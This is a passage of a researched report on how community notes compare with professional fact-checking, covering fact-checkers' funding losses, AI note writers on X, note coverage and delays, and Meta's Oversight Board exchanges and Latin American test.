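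When the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) asked members in early 2025 what they expected from Meta's exit from fact-checking in the United States, 30% said they would produce fewer fact-checks, 29% that they would cut staff and 8% that they might have to close, while 23% expected no effect. A year later, in the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 38% said they had cut staff during 2025, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Fewer organisations covered each topic the survey listed. The share checking claims about climate science fell from about 75% to 55.5%, and the share covering public health also fell. These declines matter because notes on health and science cite fact-checkers more than most notes do. However, 62% said their audience had grown.

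There were other causes besides Meta. The United States government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, in the same year, and TikTok's share of fact-checkers' revenue more than halved. Logically Facts, an Irish-based fact-checker, stopped publishing after it lost its income from both Meta and TikTok. According to *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped in 2025 and only ten started. The total fell by about 6%, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026. Most projects are still running, and Meta still pays fact-checkers outside the United States.

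Borenstein and colleagues infer from the links that less fact-checking would weaken notes, but they don't measure this effect. It would probably appear slowly, because old fact-checks usually stay online. One note in the paper cites a 2005 Snopes article in response to a popular essay. If fact-checkers did less work, notes on new claims would suffer first, while notes on familiar hoaxes could keep using the archive for years.

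### Notes written by AI

All of this assumes that people write the notes, but they now write fewer than half of the published ones. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight AI accounts that wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, one AI writer run by X's own team produced 52% of helpful notes. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one.

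X's AI writer starts from posts that users have asked about or questioned. Two language models search the web to draft notes, and either can stop without writing one if it finds too little evidence. Other models then reject drafts that contributors seem unlikely to rate as helpful. One of the writing models was trained further on what people found helpful in the past. If raters favour fact-checking links, this training could make the model use more of them, but Miller and colleagues do not break down the sources it cites.

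In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report on a different AI writer, which they built and ran on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The AI writer cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, and the human writers cited it in 0.7% of theirs. For Reuters, which publishes both news and fact-checks, the shares were 7.7% and 1.6%. The human writers linked to other posts on X more often, in 18.7% of their notes compared with 4.2% of the AI writer's. The share of the AI writer's notes that cited Snopes alone was higher than the share of notes in Stewart and colleagues' data that cited any IFCN member.

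Li and Bakker stress that this pattern describes their own system. Their instructions asked for sources from across the political spectrum, and another system might behave differently. But there is reason to expect something similar elsewhere, because a program that searches the web for every claim will tend to find a fact-check if one exists, while a volunteer may not bother to look. Some of the 29 professionals interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) also thought that AI could help notes by finding earlier fact-checks.

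AI could also reduce dependence on fact-checkers, since it can go through official documents much faster than a volunteer. It is less suited to claims that nobody has written about yet. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim and later deleted it. The BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had to establish that the video was new before any note writer, human or AI, could cite that finding.

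Fact-checkers get little in return for supplying AI writers with material. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 63% said they did not block AI companies' software from collecting their articles, and only 2.9% had a formal agreement with such a company.

### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could use the closure of Logically Facts to test how far notes depend on fact-checkers. Logically Facts covered Europe and India and was on Borenstein and colleagues' list of fact-checkers. Researchers could compare notes on the subjects it covered, before and after it closed, with notes on subjects that other fact-checkers continued to cover. If contributors switched to other sources and X published as many notes as before, just as quickly, then contributors had cited Logically Facts without needing it. The use of AI writers grew rapidly in the same period, so researchers would have to analyze human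 and AI notes separately.

Researchers could also follow a single claim over time and compare notes written before and after the first fact-check appeared. This would account for the possibility that fact-checkers choose easier claims, though later note writers would also have had more time to find other evidence.

The cleanest test of how much notes depend on fact-checkers would be an experiment with an AI note writer. X has released the code for its own, so a researcher could run it twice on the same posts, once normally and once with fact-checking sites removed from its search results, and have contributors rate both sets of notes. If the notes written without those sites were rated almost as highly, the AI writer would be using fact-checks mostly for convenience. Some fact-checkers' findings would still reach it through news stories, so the experiment would give a minimum for how much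 it depends on fact-checkers. To test how much human writers depend on them, a similar experiment could give some volunteers a list of relevant fact-checks and others no list.

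## Whether notes can do the fact-checkers' job, and what platforms have done since

Notes might need fact-checkers as sources, but fact-checkers also rated posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta labelled the posts they rated false and showed them to fewer people. Even if volunteers could write notes without citing fact-checks, they could still be a poor substitute for that work.

### The case for notes alone

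Volunteers can add a note to a senator's post, or to an opinion that leaves out an important fact. Meta's fact-checkers weren't allowed to rate either. A wrong note also does less harm than a wrong "False" rating, because the platform doesn't reduce the post's reach. The Oversight Board has many doubts about notes, but it accepts that adding information can be a more proportionate response than restricting a post when misinformation isn't dangerous enough to remove.

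The bridging algorithm helps Meta answer the charge of bias, since no single organisation decides which notes appear. Notes also draw on far more people. The Board had found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. By September 2026, Meta's American programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes. More than 200 million people saw a note in July, according to company figures that Mündges (2026) discusses in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. Mantzarlis reported in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) that, according to a Meta spokesperson, notes label twice as many posts on a given day as the American fact-checking programme did.

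Research on X supports parts of this case. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes there, cite three studies. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced spread by 62%, and found that a note roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post. Separately, Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted notes more than bare labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics.

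The result on trust is weaker than it looks because Drolsbach and colleagues compared an explanation written by volunteers with a label that had no explanation. Their participants may have liked having an explanation, whoever wrote it. A platform might earn the same trust by printing two sentences from a fact-check under a post.

How much a note reduces total sharing depends heavily on when it appears. If a post would have received 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 of them come before the note appears, cutting the other 200 by 46% prevents 92 reposts, about 9% of the total. Meta tries to make up for late notes by notifying some of the people who had already reposted or commented on the post. The evidence is also mixed, despite the two large percentages. Another analysis by Chuai's team, cited by Borenstein and colleagues, found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

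### The case for combining them

In May 2025, two of the Copenhagen researchers, Augenstein and Warren, and 14 co-authors released *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that platforms should not choose between notes and professional fact-checkers, and calls the choice a "false dichotomy". It reviews earlier research and contains no new measurements. Three of the 16 authors work for fact-checking organisations.

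They suggest dividing the work by difficulty. Volunteers would handle claims that somebody has already debunked, using software to find the earlier fact-check. Fact-checkers would then have more time for new, high-risk claims, where the answer may not be online and they have to call a witness or an expert, as the Associated Press did when checking a claim about Thailand's vaccine contract. Volunteers could also flag claims that deserve a full investigation.

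Augenstein and colleagues also want fact-checkers to review stalled notes. If partisan objections are holding back a note that has some support, a fact-checker could approve it. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network went further in its submission to the Oversight Board, proposing a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers. A platform might publish their notes automatically or give their votes more weight.

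Both ideas would change what a published note means, which at present is that people who usually disagree found it helpful. If a fact-checker can publish a note over one camp's objections, that camp has the same reason to distrust it as it had to distrust Meta's old labels. But requiring agreement can hide a correction even when the evidence is clear, and Augenstein and colleagues object to voting on facts as if they were matters of opinion. It would be safer to start by showing contributors relevant fact-checks while they write, which would help them without changing the vote.

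The vote probably does not remove bias either. Augenstein and colleagues cite research showing that most sources in notes are left-leaning news outlets, and that contributors propose notes on Republicans' posts more often than on Democrats' and find those notes more helpful. This could reflect bias among contributors, or more misleading posts from Republicans. The same two explanations could apply if fact-checkers' ratings showed this pattern.

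### Which posts get a note

Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for notes on posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. He found them on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines, nicotine pouches as a treatment for neurological disorders, and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. That is reasonable, but even on X, after more than five years, about four in five of the fact-checked posts had no note.

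Because Mantzarlis started with posts that AFP had chosen, his figures leave out any misleading posts that volunteers noted but AFP never examined. He accepts that notes may cover more posts overall. But he shows that volunteers and professionals mostly correct different posts, so a platform that drops its fact-checkers loses most of the corrections they would have made, even if notes correct other posts.

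Meta's claim to label twice as many posts is hard to interpret. Meta copied fact-checkers' labels onto matching posts, so a single rating could produce thousands of labels. Mündges, who writes from the fact-checkers' side, compares the 50,000 American notes with the 49.34 million pieces of content that Meta labelled in the European Union in 2025, but this is unfair to notes because the European figure includes automatically labelled copies. He also writes that every copy needs a new note, but Meta lets contributors approve an existing note for nearly identical posts.

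The European figure, however, works out at about 135,000 labels a day, which casts doubt on Meta's own comparison. Meta publishes an average of 240 notes a day in the United States, as Mantzarlis reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026). If that is twice the old number, the figure for the American fact-checking programme was about 120 a day, or 12 for each of its ten partners. A partner could believably have rated 12 posts a day by hand, but 12 is far too low if it includes copies. Meta's Spanish-language announcement compared the volume of notes with "independent fact-checks", which is consistent with counting only the posts rated by hand. Notes probably outnumber the fact-checkers' individual ratings, but the old programme probably labelled many more posts than notes do. Mündges knows of no public data on the American programme that would confirm or refute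 this.

### Election claims

Opposing camps should find it hardest to agree on politics. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard searched X for false claims about the American midterm elections before the vote on 3 November 2026 and found that 93.1% had no note. Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188 if the percentage refers to posts. One post falsely claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

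NewsGuard did not measure how many of these posts professional fact-checkers would have reached, and Meta's old rules would have barred them from rating a candidate's post. The figures also don't show whether contributors wrote no notes or wrote good ones that failed to win agreement. The second problem is common on X. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. In 74% of cases, users never saw those notes. The Board also cites research suggesting that 5–20% of raters acting in bad faith could suppress a helpful note they targeted.

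Meta's notes during the same campaign were more mixed. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November, and used an AI model to identify those about American politics. He checked 5% of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were political, and some corrected politicians, so the need for agreement evidently does not prevent notes on politics. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

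These results do not show that Meta's notes did better than X's, because Mantzarlis started from published notes and NewsGuard from false claims. Researchers would need data that Meta has not released to find out what share of false election posts on Facebook received a note. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would publish data comparable to X's. So far it offers a page linking to about 40 notes from the previous day, and Mantzarlis got his larger collection from a data feed behind that page. Meta declined to tell him what it plans to release.

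### How long notes take

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, measured delays on X for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. *Better with Experience* (2026) gives more recent figures, but only for notes on health posts.

| Notes measured | Delay | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | From post to first helpful note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
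| All subjects (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | From writing a note to helpful status | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| Health (*Better with Experience*) | From post to first note | 6.1–7.1 hours | Not given |
| Health (*Better with Experience*) | From writing a note to a verdict, helpful or not | 6.4–7.3 hours | Not given |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few notes arrive very late. For a typical post that ends up with a note, the wait is well under a day. But the figures for verdicts and helpful notes make the system look better than it is, because they leave out the notes that never reach those stages.

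Razuvayevskaya and colleagues call the average of 65.7 hours comparable to the delay of professional fact-checkers, who reportedly take up to four days on average. That is a little harsh on the notes, since 65.7 hours is less than three days. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, write that notes appear faster than professional fact-checks. Augenstein and colleagues, however, cite a study in which the crowd was faster than the experts in fewer than 6% of cases. Old hoaxes may explain part of the conflict, because if a claim has circulated before, the fact-check can be older than the post, and no volunteer can respond sooner than that. Meta's software could also put an existing label on a new copy without waiting for a vote.

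AI writers have shortened the wait for a note to be proposed. Miller and colleagues report that since September 2025, when AI writers began, they have helped raise the number of helpful notes on X by 86%. X's own AI writer is usually the first to propose a note on posts where it competes with others. But people still have to rate the notes. De and colleagues studied a feature that X introduced in February 2026, in which an AI drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements. The suggestions made the notes better, but these notes took longer to get a verdict than other notes and X published fewer of them, largely because too few people rated them. Meta has told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to admit AI writers, though contributors may use AI to help them write.

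### The Oversight Board and the test in Latin America

TikTok and YouTube have also introduced features modelled on notes, but Meta has gone furthest in treating notes as a replacement. In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded notes beyond the United States. It did not ask whether notes work or whether to keep fact-checkers, so the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion in its March 2026 opinion. The Board advised Meta to stay out of countries in crisis or long-running conflict and, at first, out of those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also asked Meta to prove it could protect contributors' identities before introducing notes in repressive countries with weak civil societies.

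The Board nevertheless argued that reducing support for fact-checkers "will likely impact community notes", since contributors may have fewer reliable sources to cite, and that the effect may be greater where reliable media are scarce. As evidence, it quoted the Copenhagen preprint's statement that notes cite fact-checkers "up to five times more than previously reported", attributing it only to "one recent research study". It also repeated the finding that fact-checkers are the third most cited source. The prediction is reasonable, especially for places with few other sources, but both numbers come from mismatched comparisons and do little to support it.

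Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, that it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation. It agreed to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but it did not commit to the schedule the Board had asked for, a report every six months on how Meta applied the criteria to each country.

On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico and Argentina. Contributors there can sign up, write notes and rate them, but other users cannot see the notes, and fact-checking continues. Once Meta is confident that notes work well in a country, it intends to start publishing them and move away from fact-checking there. Meta had given no timeline, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). AFP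 is one of Meta's paid partners in the region. Mündges adds that Meta has not named any result that would make it keep the fact-checkers.

Because the notes are hidden, the test can't measure whether they change what readers believe or share. It could measure coverage, however. Both systems are running in the same countries, so Meta can count how many of the posts that fact-checkers rate false also get a note that contributors find helpful, and whether the note or the rating comes first. Publishing both figures for each country would support Meta's case better than its totals for contributors and views.

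The Oversight Board replied the next day with its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026). Its co-chairs said that some of the chosen countries "certainly" had the risk factors they had warned about. They had not yet received Meta's first report on how it would assess those risks, and they wanted Meta to review the American programme and release data on it before expanding. In Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, the International Fact-Checking Network named specific countries: Nicaragua, which has abolished elections; Venezuela, which has long been unstable; and El Salvador and Ecuador, which have well-documented disinformation networks. Meta's spokesperson did not address this criticism directly and said only that fact-checking was not changing "at this time".

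The co-chairs also found a weakness in Meta's reasoning. Meta had told the Oversight Board that notes and fact-checking serve two distinct purposes. If so, the success of notes is no reason to end fact-checking. Meta could still decide that fact-checking is not worth its cost, but it would have to argue that separately.

### Keeping, integrating or dropping fact-checkers

According to the Copenhagen study, a platform that keeps paying fact-checkers also funds sources that volunteers use in their notes, particularly on health and conspiracy theories. This benefit is modest, since about 7% of published notes in the study cite a fact-check. Competitors also share in it, because contributors on X can cite an article that Meta helped to fund. A better reason to keep paying fact-checkers is that they check posts that volunteers miss.

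In the study, notes with fact-checking links generally got higher ratings, which suggests that if a platform includes fact-checkers in its notes system, their notes could often win approval from raters without special treatment. But some raters still complained about the sources, so it would help if fact-checkers explained their evidence in the note itself.

If a platform drops fact-checkers, most of its notes would probably be unaffected, because most do not cite them. The study suggests that the most affected notes would be those about conspiracy theories, recurring false stories, and new claims that nobody else has investigated. A single platform can avoid much of this harm if others keep paying fact-checkers, since its contributors can still cite their articles. Meta is in that position in the United States, where volunteers can still link to PolitiFact. But Meta is also one of the largest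 funders of fact-checking worldwide, so if it stops paying everywhere, there may be no funder of similar size to replace it.
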